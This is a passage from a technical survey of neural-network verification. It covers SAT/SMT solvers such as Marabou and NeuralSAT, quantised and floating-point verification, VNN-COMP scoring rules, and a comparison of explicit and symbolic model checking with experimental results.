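To solve a query in parallel, Marabou splits it into parts, each with a time limit. If a part times out, Marabou splits it again and gives the new parts more time. Splitting by halving the range of an input works well for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but poorly for an image with hundreds of pixels. In that case, Marabou can instead split on whether a neuron is active or inactive. Amir and colleagues choose the neuron by its *polarity*, (u + l)/(u − l), where l and u are the bounds on its weighted sum. A polarity near 0 means that the two cases cover about equal parts of the range between the bounds. For example, bounds of −10 and 10 give a polarity of 0. Bounds of −10 and 1 give about −0.8, and one case will probably be much easier to solve than the other.

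Extending Marabou to binarized neurons takes only a small change because, like a ReLU, a binarized neuron has two linear cases, one for each sign of its weighted sum. Marabou repairs a wrong output by setting it to match the sign of the sum, and splits into the two cases when necessary. The solver cannot express "less than 0" exactly, so it uses "at most −ε" for a small constant ε.

Amir and colleagues first tested a binarized digit classifier with 784 real-valued inputs on 500 robustness queries. Each query had a limit of 5,000 seconds on eight cores. Marabou solved 458 queries, but 218 without polarity-based splitting. Turning off either symbolic bounds or the linear programming step slightly increased the number solved. Half of the queries allowed each pixel to change by at least 1, the full range of brightness in the data, so many of them may have had easily found counterexamples.

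The second test used an XNOR-Net, an image classifier in which binarized layers alternate with max-pooling. Marabou solved 203 of 300 queries within two hours each. This was the first verification of a network that combines binarized and other layers. Marabou proved robustness in 138 cases, taking 9 seconds on average, and found counterexamples in the other 65, taking 22 minutes on average. This suggests that the bounds worked well but the search for violating inputs worked badly. The network was small, with three filters in its first convolutional layer and two in its second, and it was only 71 percent accurate. Amir and colleagues did not compare Marabou with SAT-based tools.

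### NeuralSAT and learned activation patterns

Reluplex can jump back over several splits, but it does not keep a clause that would prevent the same conflict elsewhere in the search. Duong and colleagues argue that it therefore fails to use what makes SAT solvers fast. They make the same criticism of Ehlers's solver, although his description does include clause learning. Their verifier, NeuralSAT, gives every ReLU a Boolean variable, assigns values to these variables by conflict-driven search, and uses a theory solver based on bounds.

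After each guess, the theory solver uses linear programming to check whether the constraints of the fixed neurons have a solution. It then computes bounds for the whole network and compares them with the property. Finally, it fixes every ReLU whose bounds no longer include both positive and negative sums. This last step adds about 4 percent to the running time on average.

Duong and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with x1 between −1 and 1, x2 between −2 and 2, and the following neurons:

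- h3 = ReLU(−0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1)
- h4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = −h3 + h4 − 1

The property is that y never exceeds 0, so NeuralSAT searches for an input with y > 0.

1. The initial bounds give y ≤ 1, which proves nothing. NeuralSAT guesses that h4 is inactive.
2. Now y = −h3 − 1, which is at most −1. This contradicts y > 0, so NeuralSAT learns the clause "h4 is active" and undoes the guess.
3. With h4 active, x1 + x2 must be greater than 1. The lower bound of h3 rises to 0.5, so h3 must be active too.
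4. Both ReLUs are now linear, and y = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3, which is at most −0.5. This contradicts y > 0 without depending on any guess, so the property holds.

One guess was enough. In a larger network, a learned clause might state that neurons 12, 40 and 97 cannot all be active.

NeuralSAT also restarts its search when it seems stuck, after 300 branches or 50 seconds. It discards its guesses, keeps the learned clauses, and tries the neurons in a different order. Duong and colleagues tested this on 60 difficult robustness problems they generated for image classifiers with 9,000 to 49,000 neurons. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, NeuralSAT solved 58 with up to three restarts and 38 without any. Restarts also reduced the median number of guesses by 9 percent.

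Both versions learned clauses, so the 53 percent measures the effect of restarts on a solver that already learns clauses. Duong and colleagues argue that restarts and clause learning should be used together, because a restart without learned clauses would just be a new attempt in a different random order. That is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of clause learning. The verifier α-β-CROWN, which relies on fast bounds and splitting and learns no clauses, solved all 60 problems.

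A comparison with Marabou does not resolve the question either. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, NeuralSAT and the 2021 version of Marabou both settled 184 of 186 queries, and Marabou failed to run on the large image networks. Duong and colleagues also cite as evidence the length of the learned clauses, which averaged 16 literals for a network with 62,464 neurons. A clause of that length could exclude 2^62,448 activation patterns, but this is only one 65,536th of all the patterns, and many of the excluded patterns may be impossible anyway.

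### Reusing conflicts between queries

Verifiers often run a series of similar queries on the same network, for example to find the largest distance at which an image is robust. Normally they start each query from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) saves the combinations of active and inactive neurons found to be impossible in one query and reuses them in later ones.

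Reusing a conflict in a later query is safe only if the later query's inputs and forbidden outputs lie within those of the earlier one. In the small network with output h1 + h2, the query y > 1 for x between −1 and 1 yields the conflict "h1 cannot be active". This conflict remains valid for x between −0.5 and 0.5, but not for x between −2 and 2, because x = 1.5 makes h1 active and gives y = 1.5. A search for the robustness distance therefore passes conflicts only from larger distances to smaller ones.

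Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou, with the SAT solver CaDiCaL to manage the saved conflicts, and tested it on three tasks:

- *Finding the robustness distance.* For 1,000 images of digits, the average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, a speedup of 1.35. The number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.
- *Dividing the input range.* The queries came from training a network that certifies a controller for docking spacecraft. When Marabou could not settle a query in time, it halved the input range and passed the conflicts on to both halves. For the 491 queries that needed this, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds, a speedup of 1.92.
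- *Explaining a decision.* The task was to find a small set of pixels that guarantees the classification of a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that could be reused. For these, the average explanation shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, which is hardly an improvement.

The method has little overhead and can be added to other verifiers that split on neurons, but it needs a suitable series of queries. Even in the first task, Marabou recorded about 107 conflicts per image, but inherited conflicts pruned a case or fixed a neuron only about eight times.

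### Removing some of the binary choices

Another way to shrink the search is to need fewer choices in the first place. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, do this for the mixed-integer encoding, which normally has one 0-or-1 variable for every ReLU that the bounds leave undecided. They start from the identity

ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2.

To find a lower bound on a network's output, the solver minimises the output. If |z| has a positive weight in the output, the solver can replace |z| with a variable that must be at least z and at least −z. Minimisation pushes this variable down until it equals |z|, so no 0-or-1 choice is needed. If the weight is negative, minimisation would push the variable up without limit, so the 0-or-1 choice is still needed. For an upper bound, positive and negative weights swap roles.

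In the small network with y = h1 + h2, both weights are positive, so the lower bound on y needs no binary variables and the upper bound needs two. The standard encoding needs two for each bound, so the total falls from four to two. Proving that y never exceeds 1 still takes two binary variables, because the proof uses the upper bound. The trick works only for the last hidden layer. In earlier layers, the absolute values appear in constraints instead of in the quantity to be minimised, so every undecided ReLU keeps its binary variable.

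Xu and colleagues compared the two encodings on ten networks with 250 to 1,800 hidden neurons, using 100 images for each network and a time limit of 2,000 seconds. The new encoding solved one to six more images per network. It reduced the average time by 1.8 to 23.5 percent when timeouts counted as 2,000 seconds, and by 10.0 to 34.4 percent when they were left out. On seven hard cases with a higher time limit, it saved 21 to 61 percent of the time.

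Xu and colleagues also built a complete verifier, LayerABS, which treats each layer in turn as if it were the last and uses the resulting bounds to fix neurons in later layers. On six digit classifiers it timed out on 10 to 25 of 100 images, compared with 20 to 47 for the mixed-integer verifier MIPVerify and 48 to 69 for Marabou. Most of this advantage comes from the tighter bounds. When they put the standard encoding back into LayerABS, it timed out on only 12 to 26 images, and the average time rose by less than 10 percent.

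## Checking the machine arithmetic that networks run on

The SMT encodings of ReLU networks treat every value as a real number with unlimited precision. A computer stores each value in a fixed number of bits and rounds the results of its calculations to fit. A property proved for the real-valued network can therefore be false for the program that runs.

### One function, two answers

Consider a network with one input x and the output

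y = ReLU(0.5x) + ReLU(0.5x).

In real arithmetic, y equals x whenever x is at least 0, so x = 1 gives y = 1. If the hardware stores only integers and rounds each term down, both terms become 0 instead of 0.5, so y is 0. If a programmer merged the two terms into ReLU(x), the same hardware would return 1. The result depends on how the program computes the function, and a proof over the real numbers does not cover this.

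Quantised networks, which save computation by using numbers of a small fixed bit width, typically 4 to 8 bits, come close to this extreme case. Most other networks use 32-bit floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with about seven significant decimal digits. Its errors are much smaller but can still violate a property. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but an input about 0.000003 larger gives 0.93749994.

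The order of operations also affects the result. Szász and colleagues point out that 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can give 0 in 64-bit floating point, because the 1 is lost when added to such a large number, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. A neuron with hundreds of inputs can add its products in many orders, and different libraries and processors use different ones. *TAO* (2025) notes that on some systems the order varies from run to run. Szász and colleagues therefore argue that the full-precision model is the wrong target for verification.

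### Numbers as rows of bits

A bit-vector encoding describes the machine's arithmetic exactly. Each number becomes a row of Boolean variables, and each operation becomes a circuit that connects the rows. An SMT solver can translate these circuits into clauses and pass them to a SAT solver, a step called bit-blasting.

For the network above, let x be a three-bit number with bits x2, x1, x0. Halving x and rounding down shifts the bits to the right, giving 0, x2, x1. Adding this number to itself gives y, with bits x2, x1, 0. To check whether y always equals x, the solver looks for an input where their bits differ. The last bit of y is always 0, so any odd x is a counterexample.

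An addition circuit works like addition on paper. Each position has three inputs: two bits and the incoming carry. The result bit is true if an odd number of these inputs are true. The outgoing carry is true if at least two are, which is the same constraint as h1 in the three-input network. Each position takes 14 clauses, 8 for the result and 6 for the carry, so the number of clauses grows in proportion to the bit width.

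Multiplication needs a larger circuit because it combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other and then adds up the rows. A simple circuit for two 8-bit numbers needs about 1,000 clauses, and one for two 32-bit numbers about 17,000. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the size. Decision diagrams for multiplication grow exponentially, which is far worse, but the solver still has to search through the circuit. Multiplying by a fixed weight needs a smaller circuit, since only the 1-bits of the weight add rows. For example, 6x is 4x + 2x, which takes two shifts and one addition.

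Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, describe a quantised neuron in three steps:

1. Compute the weighted sum of the inputs and add the bias.
2. Divide by a power of two and round down, which amounts to dropping the lowest bits.
3. Replace negative results with 0 and results above 2^N − 1 with 2^N − 1, where N is the number of output bits.

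With k-bit inputs and weights, each product needs 2k bits, and the sum of n products needs up to 2k + log2(n) + 1 bits. For 784 inputs and k = 6, the sum needs up to 23 bits. A direct translation takes about 16 million clauses for the additions alone in a layer of 64 such neurons. The linear programming methods for real-valued ReLUs are little help here, because rounding turns the ReLU's two straight pieces into steps whose number grows exponentially with the bit width.

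### Three ways to shrink the encoding

Henzinger and colleagues start with bound propagation and then simplify the formula in three ways:

- *Removing dead branches.* The last step of a neuron has three cases: too low, in range and too high. If N = 6 and the rounded sum lies between 5 and 50, the neuron passes it on unchanged, so the formula needs no choice. If the sum lies between −40 and −5, the output is always 0.
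- *Using fewer bits.* A sum that always lies between −100 and 300 fits into 10 bits, so the solver does not need the full 23.
- *Sharing multiplications.* If one neuron needs 3x and another needs 6x, the formula computes 3x once and shifts it by one bit to get 6x.

They tested a 6-bit digit classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 52,650 parameters. The table shows how many robustness questions the solver Boolector settled with two different SAT solvers behind it. Each row covers between 96 and 99 images:

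| Largest change per pixel | Earlier encoding, Lingeling | Earlier encoding, CaDiCaL | New encoding, CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 54 |

With CaDiCaL, the median time for a solved question fell from 2,798 seconds to 5 on images of digits, and from 3,105 seconds to 4 on images of clothing. Henzinger and colleagues report a speedup of more than a thousandfold, but they compare the new encoding with the old one running on Lingeling, a slower solver for this task. With both encodings on CaDiCaL, the medians for digits differ by a factor of about 560. This may understate the gain, because the new encoding's median includes harder questions that were never solved with the old one.

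Almost all of the improvement came from removing dead branches, as they found by switching off one part at a time:

| Setup | Solved (of 391) | Total time for solved questions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 318 | 7.9 hours |
| No shared multiplications | 316 | 7.7 hours |
| No reduced bit widths | 315 | 5.1 hours |
| No removal of dead branches | 88 | 83.2 hours |
| No bound propagation | 107 | 126.0 hours |

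Without dead-branch removal, the other two techniques solved fewer questions than the earlier encoding, which solved 115 with CaDiCaL. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that these techniques create extra links between variables, which hinder the quick local search that Boolector tries before bit-blasting. As with ReLU networks, using bounds to eliminate choices helps most. Large quantised networks remain difficult to verify, and Henzinger and colleagues prove that verification is harder in theory than for real-valued networks if properties may use bitwise operations on the outputs.

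### Model checking the network's code

Another approach is to verify the source code. In *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021), Sena, Song and colleagues write the network as a C program and check it with ESBMC, a general tool for finding bugs in C code. The user marks the inputs as unknown, limits their ranges with "assume" statements, and states the property with an "assert". ESBMC turns every assignment into an equation, adds the negation of the assertion, and gives the result to an SMT solver.

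Fixed-point numbers have a set number of bits before and after the binary point. In one example, the network ReLU(2·x1 − 3·x2) + ReLU(x1 + 4·x2) must output at least 2.7. For x1 = 0.749 and x2 = 0.498, the exact output is 2.745. With six fractional bits, rounding down turns the inputs into 47/64 and 31/64, and the output drops to about 2.69, below the required minimum.

The method also handles smooth activation functions by replacing them with lookup tables. The table needs 1 + 40 × 0.25/0.01 = 1,001 entries to approximate the S-shaped sigmoid function, whose slope is at most 0.25, to within 0.01 between −20 and 20. A proof about the program with the table may not hold for a program that computes the original function, and Sena and colleagues acknowledge that a coarse table could lead to wrong answers.

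They tested two small classifiers, one for iris flowers with 4 inputs, 7 hidden neurons and 3 outputs, and one for images of vowels with 25 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 4 neurons, and 5 outputs. The numbers had between 6 and 32 bits. Most runs took minutes, but the times varied by six orders of magnitude. They set no time limit, and every failed run needed too much of the machine's 128 GB of memory. At 8, 16 and 32 bits, ESBMC settled all 156 questions when the lookup tables had steps of 0.01. With steps of 0.001, it failed on 66, including all 62 that had a counterexample.

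Verification time tended to rise with the bit width up to about 15 bits and then levelled off. Rounding could both create and remove counterexamples. One property of the iris network held with 6 bits, failed with 7, and held again with 8 or more. One property of the vowel network held with 7 to 13 bits, but had counterexamples with most larger widths. A proof for one bit width therefore does not carry over to another.

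Sena and colleagues also checked one property on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 hidden neurons. ESBMC proved it for every network, in under an hour each, while Marabou timed out on 13. However, the two tools checked different versions of the networks. ESBMC checked a version that used 32-bit fixed-point numbers with only 4 fractional bits, so every value was a multiple of 1/16. Rounding this coarse can turn small weights into 0, which may have made the networks much easier to verify.

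Later tests on floating-point code were less encouraging. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, written by members of the ESBMC team, compares eight software verifiers on 912 C programs, with 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory for each. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11 percent of the programs and wrong answers for 3 percent. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also reported 121 violations that did not exist. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Most of its successes were on single functions or layers, and it solved only 38 of the 711 programs that contained a whole network.

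These results are for the 2024 versions of the tools. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs but gave ten wrong answers, while the 2026 version solved 114 and gave none. An earlier version of the benchmark had exposed an unnoticed bug in one of ESBMC's proof methods.

### Floating-point errors that invalidate a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can make a verifier's result wrong in practice. They used MIPVerify, which is complete in principle but relies on an optimisation package that computes in floating point. The networks were small image classifiers for digits and colour photographs. They took 64 images that MIPVerify had declared robust and searched, for each one, for a permitted change that made the running network give a different answer. They did this with five standard implementations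 of the same network, for a total of 320 cases.

Jia and Rinard found violations in 82 cases, with at least one in every implementation. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors did worst, with violations in 32 of its 64 cases. The most accurate implementation in this test had 8. Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify would accept, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary images. They do show that MIPVerify's guarantee cannot be relied on when someone is looking for exceptions.

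CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation, did not certify any of the borderline digit images as robust, because its looser bounds happened to leave enough margin. That margin is not a guarantee, since Jia and Rinard constructed a special network for which CROWN gave a false proof.

A tempting remedy is to verify a slightly larger region than necessary, but without a bound on the rounding error, nobody knows how much larger it has to be. Jia and Rinard discuss three more reliable options:

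- *Exact arithmetic.* The verifier could compute with fractions, but its proof would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which standard libraries do not offer.
- *Conservative rounding.* The verifier could round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and include the network's own rounding errors in them. This is more practical, but the bounds have to match the implementation, and a faster convolution method could invalidate them.
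- *Quantisation.* If all activations are multiples of s0, all weights are multiples of s1, and the biases fit the same grid, every exact weighted sum is a multiple of s0·s1. As long as the computed sum is off by less than half of that, rounding it to the nearest multiple gives the exact value. With s0 = 1/16 and s1 = 1/64, any error below 1/2,048 disappears.

Binarized networks are the extreme case of quantisation, so a proof about their neurons' counts applies directly to the machine.

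A real-number proof can also be usable if the effect of rounding is bounded separately. Suppose the correct class leads every other class by at least 0.5 throughout a region, and rounding changes each score by at most 0.2. The correct class still leads by at least 0.1 in the deployed network. If rounding could change each score by 0.3, the proof would no longer be enough.

QEBVerif bounds the difference between a network and its quantised version, and *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) studies the same error with zonotopes, geometric shapes that can represent how errors in different neurons are related. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses robustness proofs based on a limit on how fast the output can change. QVIP encodes the quantised network itself as an integer linear program, which avoids bit-vectors.

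### How the 2026 competition judged borderline answers

Numerical error is also a problem for the field's annual competition, which has to decide whether a reported counterexample is real. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the property's limits, as long as they were within a small tolerance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that this relaxed the property being checked. One tool could prove the original property while another reported a counterexample to the relaxed version, and both answers could count as correct.

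In 2026, the organisers checked every reported input against the permitted range with no tolerance. They then ran the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software and sorted the results into classes:

| Input within the permitted range | Output violates the property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, exactly | Full points, and tools that claimed a proof lose points |
| Yes | Only with a tolerance of 10^-4 | Full points, but no penalty for tools that claimed a proof |
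| No | Any | Not a valid counterexample |

For example, if a violation means an output of at least 1, an output of 1.00001 counts as a full counterexample. An output of 0.99995 falls into the tolerance class, because the tool that reported it may have performed the operations in a different order and computed a slightly higher value.

The organisers describe the rule as a compromise. The reference run also uses floating point, so its rounding errors can push an output across the limit. A tool could then lose points for a proof that is correct over the real numbers. Using the same software for every check makes the verdict reproducible, but a different implementation might give a different verdict. The rule also covers only counterexamples, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample to it.

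Most verifiers in the competition treat networks as if they computed with exact real numbers. One exception is PyRAT, which came third in 2026. Its developers say that its bounds remain sound under floating-point rounding, but they claim this only for runs on CPUs, and PyRAT also uses GPUs for large networks.

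## Memory and time compared across explicit and symbolic methods

Symbolic methods often handle problems that explicit checking cannot. Lower memory use explains this only when explicit checking would have to store a very large set, such as the reachable states of a system with feedback. For a yes/no question about a feed-forward network, symbolic methods usually need more memory than listing the inputs, but they can be much faster because they rule out many inputs in one step.

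### What each method has to store

| Method | What it stores | How storage grows | What time depends on | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, feed-forward network | the network and one input | with the size of the network | number of inputs | time |
| Explicit, system with feedback | every state found so far | with the number of reachable states and the size of each | number of states and transitions | memory |
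| BDD | diagrams of sets and functions | with the structure of the function and the variable order, exponentially at worst | sizes of the diagrams, number of rounds, reordering | memory |
| SAT | clauses or native constraints, current values, learned clauses | with the size of the network, plus learned clauses, which the solver can delete | number of conflicts, exponential at worst | time |
| SMT | arithmetic constraints, bounds, open cases, learned clauses | with the size of the network, and for bit-vectors also with the bit width | number of case splits and the cost of each | time |

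The last column describes tendencies, and an experiment's set-up can change the outcome. Sena and colleagues' SMT runs had no time limit, so they failed only by running out of memory. When Zhang and colleagues used more processor cores, some runs that had timed out ran out of memory instead.

### Listing 2.45 trillion images

A black-and-white image with 784 pixels fits into 98 bytes. The number of images within five pixel flips of it is

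1 + 784 + C(784, 2) + C(784, 3) + C(784, 4) + C(784, 5) = 2,452,665,059,237,

where C(784, 2) is the number of ways to choose two pixels out of 784, and so on. Storing all these images would take about 240 terabytes. A decision diagram of the same set has 4,674 nodes, which take about 93 kilobytes at 20 bytes per node.

Although the diagram is much smaller than the full list of images, a verifier that tests the images one at a time doesn't need to store the list. It can reuse the same 98 bytes for every image. For P11, one of the networks that Zhang and colleagues compiled, the weights take up another 4 kilobytes. The diagrams for P11 at this distance take about 11 megabytes on average, so the symbolic method needs far more memory than testing the images one at a time.

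Time is the obstacle to listing the images. At a million per second, this would take 28 days, while compiling the larger region within six flips took four minutes. Each image is an independent task, so a thousand processors would finish the list in about 41 minutes.

Memory does matter if the counterexamples must be stored. Zhang and colleagues found about 2.8 billion counterexamples within four flips of one image. Counting them requires only one extra number in memory, but listing them all would take about 270 gigabytes. The diagrams for this network and distance averaged less than 2 megabytes.

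### A controller in a loop

A network that controls a system affects its own future inputs. The ACAS Xu networks give steering advice once per second, and each turn changes the distances and angles they receive next. To prove that the aircraft never collide, a verifier has to follow sequences of states, and an explicit verifier would normally need a Visited list.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, combine explicit and symbolic checking for this task. They round the state before it enters the network and then work backwards from collisions:

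1. Divide all collisions into small cells of position, speed and heading. Two aircraft count as colliding if they are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. Each cell is a polytope, a region bounded by linear inequalities.
2. Compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This takes one matrix multiplication per cell, because the equations of motion are linear for a fixed turn rate.
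3. List the rounded states in the resulting region and run the network on each. Keep the parts of the region where the network gives the advice that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from the remaining parts. Stop when nothing remains, or when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's operating range. In the second case, the rounded system can steer from a normal starting position into a collision.

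The polytopes cover infinitely many positions, while the network only has to run on a finite list of inputs. The program follows one chain of states at a time. Because it keeps no list of visited states, it may repeat work, and in theory a chain could continue forever, though Bak and Tran never saw this happen.

They found collisions in the original, unrounded system, even though they assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight. With stricter limits on the controlled aircraft's speed, they proved the rounded system safe under the same assumptions, checking for collisions once per second.

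### Bounded model checking

SAT solvers offer another way to check a system with feedback without storing its states. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999), in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, introduced bounded model checking, which searches for a single counterexample of limited length. The formula contains one copy of the state variables for each step:

I(s0) and T(s0, s1) and … and T(s(k−1), sk) and (bad(s0) or … or bad(sk)).

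I describes the initial states, T describes the transitions, and "bad" describes the forbidden states. Any solution is a counterexample that lists every step. If there is no solution, the program increases k by one and tries again, so the first counterexample it finds is as short as possible.

The three-bit shift register from the section on decision diagrams starts at 000, and the property to check is that it never reaches 111. For k = 0, 1 and 2, the formula has no solution because the last bit is still one of the original zeros. For k = 3, the solver finds the path 000, 100, 110, 111. By that step, the diagram method would have computed the set of all eight states, while the solver used 12 variables and found one path. For a 100-bit register, the formula for k = 100 has 10,100 variables.

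Some properties require that something eventually happens. A counterexample to such a property is an infinite path, so the solver looks for a path whose last state leads back to an earlier one. In an example from Biere and colleagues, a shift register should become empty, but a design error feeds it a 1 at every step. The solver finds a path on which the register stays at 111 forever.

A proof is harder to obtain than a counterexample. If there is no solution for k = 20, a counterexample with 21 steps may still exist. To prove that the system never enters a forbidden state, k has to be at least the system's *diameter*, the largest number of steps needed to get from one state to any other state reachable from it. Biere and colleagues knew of no efficient way to compute the diameter. A SAT solver can instead find the length of the longest path without a repeated state, but this is sometimes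 far larger than the diameter. If every state leads directly to every other, the diameter is 1, while the longest such path visits all the states.

Feed-forward networks avoid this problem, because the computation ends after the last layer and a single formula covers all of it.

Biere and colleagues compared the method with SMV, a model checker based on decision diagrams. One test was a barrel shifter, a circuit that rotates the contents of a set of registers by one position at each step. They used two SAT procedures, SATO and PROVE, and obtained a full proof because they could also establish how large k had to be:

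| Registers | SMV (diagrams) | SATO | PROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 s, 83 MB | 60 s, 2 MB | 1 s, 2 MB |
| 6 | 509 s, 447 MB | 364 s, 4 MB | 2 s, 3 MB |
| 7 | over 1 GB | 1,252 s, 6 MB | 2 s, 4 MB |
| 8 | – | 2,160 s, 9 MB | 7 s, 5 MB |
| 9 | – | over 21 hours | 16 s, 9 MB |
| 10 | – | – | 55 s, 11 MB |

SMV ran out of memory at seven registers. SATO needed only a few megabytes but ran out of time at nine. PROVE did well on both memory and time, so the choice of search procedure mattered as much as the choice between diagrams and SAT. Biere and colleagues deliberately picked circuits on which diagrams were known to perform badly, so these figures are weak evidence about typical circuits.

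In SAT solving, using more memory does not always save much time. On a 16-bit multiplier, SATO took 23,970 seconds and at most 1 megabyte when it kept only short learned clauses. When it also kept long ones, it took 22,578 seconds, about 6 percent less, and used up to 31 megabytes.

### Trading time for memory with diagrams

Decision diagrams can also be too slow even when plenty of memory is free. In *Formal Verification of a Flash Memory Device Driver*, Kim, Choi and colleagues checked a function that reads several sectors of a Samsung flash memory at once. Their largest case with the diagram-based checker NuSMV had seven physical units and seven sectors of data. It took about 11 hours but used only 550 megabytes of memory on a machine with 32 gigabytes.

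In these experiments, NuSMV spent over 90 percent of its time reordering variables to save memory by keeping the diagrams small. The function's nested loops made this take longer, since the search needed 37 to 53 rounds and NuSMV reordered the variables in each one. Kim and colleagues mention a flight guidance model that performed better, despite having more than twice as many variables as one of theirs, because it needed fewer than ten rounds.

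Tests by Biere and colleagues show the same trade-off between time and memory in two versions of SMV. For a circuit that gives seven users exclusive access to a shared resource, the standard version took 9,985 seconds and used 24 megabytes. A version that divides up the transition relation differently took 6,563 seconds and used 833 megabytes.

### Why explicit checking survives for protocols

State counts can be misleading when comparing explicit and symbolic model checkers. *Generating an ATL Model Checker using an Attribute Grammar* (Stoica and Stoica, 2018) reports that, on the software of a distributed storage system, the explicit checker SPIN handled 10^8 states and the symbolic checker RULEBASE handled 10^150. But SPIN's model had three processes, while RULEBASE could not represent enough information for more than two.

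SPIN's memory use depends mainly on the number of reachable states, while that of a diagram-based tool depends more on the number of variables and the links between them. Adding many states may not increase the memory a diagram needs, but a few extra variables can make it unmanageable even if they add few reachable states.

Ciardo, Zhao and Jin (2009), in *Parallel symbolic state-space exploration is difficult, but what is the alternative?*, explain why explicit tools remain competitive for protocols. The processes in a protocol are asynchronous, so they act at different times and in many possible orders. Decision diagrams often represent this behaviour less compactly than the behaviour of a circuit whose parts all move in step. Explicit tools can also skip many of the orders through partial order reduction. If three actions do not affect each other, their six possible orders lead to the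 same state, and checking one order can be enough. Symmetry reduction similarly treats states as equal if they differ only in which of several identical processes does what.

Explicit search is also easier to run in parallel. A hash function can assign each state to one computer, which explores it and passes any successors assigned to other computers on to them. Ciardo and colleagues report speedups close to the number of processors, though on shared-memory machines the gains level off at around 12 to 16. The most efficient diagram algorithm they know of must finish the lower parts of a diagram before the upper ones. Spreading its work over eight computers made it at most about twice as fast on many models.

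Ciardo and colleagues judge that symbolic methods beat explicit ones by a huge margin on many models that arise in practice, but that users can seldom tell in advance which models these are. They also warn that the largest diagram during a search can be orders of magnitude bigger than the final one, so a search can run out of memory even if its final diagram would be small. Parallel diagram packages have improved since 2009. For example, Zhang and colleagues achieved a 22-fold speedup with 39 workers.

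Most of the reasons for using explicit tools on protocols do not apply to a single feed-forward network. The network computes its neurons in a fixed order, so an explicit tool has no alternative orders to skip. Explicit tools do keep their advantage in parallel computing, and it is larger for networks than for protocols because the processors do not need to exchange states.

### Storing collision-avoidance tables as diagrams

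Memory is the main problem in some tasks, such as storing the original ACAS Xu tables. There are five tables, one for each previous advisory, and each covers about 90 million situations and takes up 944 megabytes. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with decision diagrams instead of neural networks.

They number the possible values of each input, such as distance or speed, and write the numbers in a Gray code, a binary code in which neighbouring values differ in only one bit. This gives 30 Boolean variables. Similar situations usually get the same advice, so the Gray code helps the diagram share nodes. For one table, automatically reordering the variables cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

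| Representation | Memory per table | Matches the table's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Full table with scores | 944 MB | yes |
| Table, per action | about 94 MB | yes |
| Decision diagrams as compiled code | 1.8 to 2.8 MB | yes |
| Neural networks | 0.5 MB | only partly |

The fairest comparison is with the 94 megabytes, because the diagrams store only the chosen advisory, while the full tables also store a score for each option. The diagrams are 34 to 52 times smaller by this measure. A table using three bits per situation would need about 34 megabytes, still at least 12 times as much as the diagrams. Leaving out the scores is a practical limitation, because ACAS Xu needs them when there is more than one intruder.

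The networks are smaller still, but they only approximate the tables. In a test of five networks, they agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of the situations where the correct advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of those where the aircraft had to turn.

This result concerns the compression of tables, and a proof about a table does not apply to a network that approximates it. Boniol and colleagues found that four of the ten properties Katz and colleagues had checked on the networks fail for at least one table. Verification did not strictly require compression, because ninety million entries are few enough to check one by one, and Boniol and colleagues did compare their generated code with every entry. Compression matters most on the aircraft, where the program has to fit into a small memory.

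### Enumerating activation patterns

Some verifiers for ReLU networks list activation patterns instead of inputs. This falls between explicit and symbolic checking, because the verifier visits the patterns one at a time, but each pattern stands for a whole region of inputs on which the network is linear. The verifier nnenum passes a geometric set of inputs through the network and splits the set whenever a ReLU is active for some of its inputs and inactive for others, so it never visits patterns that no input can produce. Jia and Rinard cite a result in which this approach took 1.7 hours on the ACAS Xu property on which Reluplex had timed out.

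In *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, Böing, Howar and colleagues apply dynamic symbolic execution, a software testing technique, to neural networks. They rewrite the network as a program in which every ReLU is an "if" statement. The tool follows both branches of each "if" and uses a solver to discard paths whose conditions contradict each other. It has to do this after every layer because generating all the paths first and checking them afterwards was already infeasible for a network with only 19 ReLUs, which has 524,288 paths.

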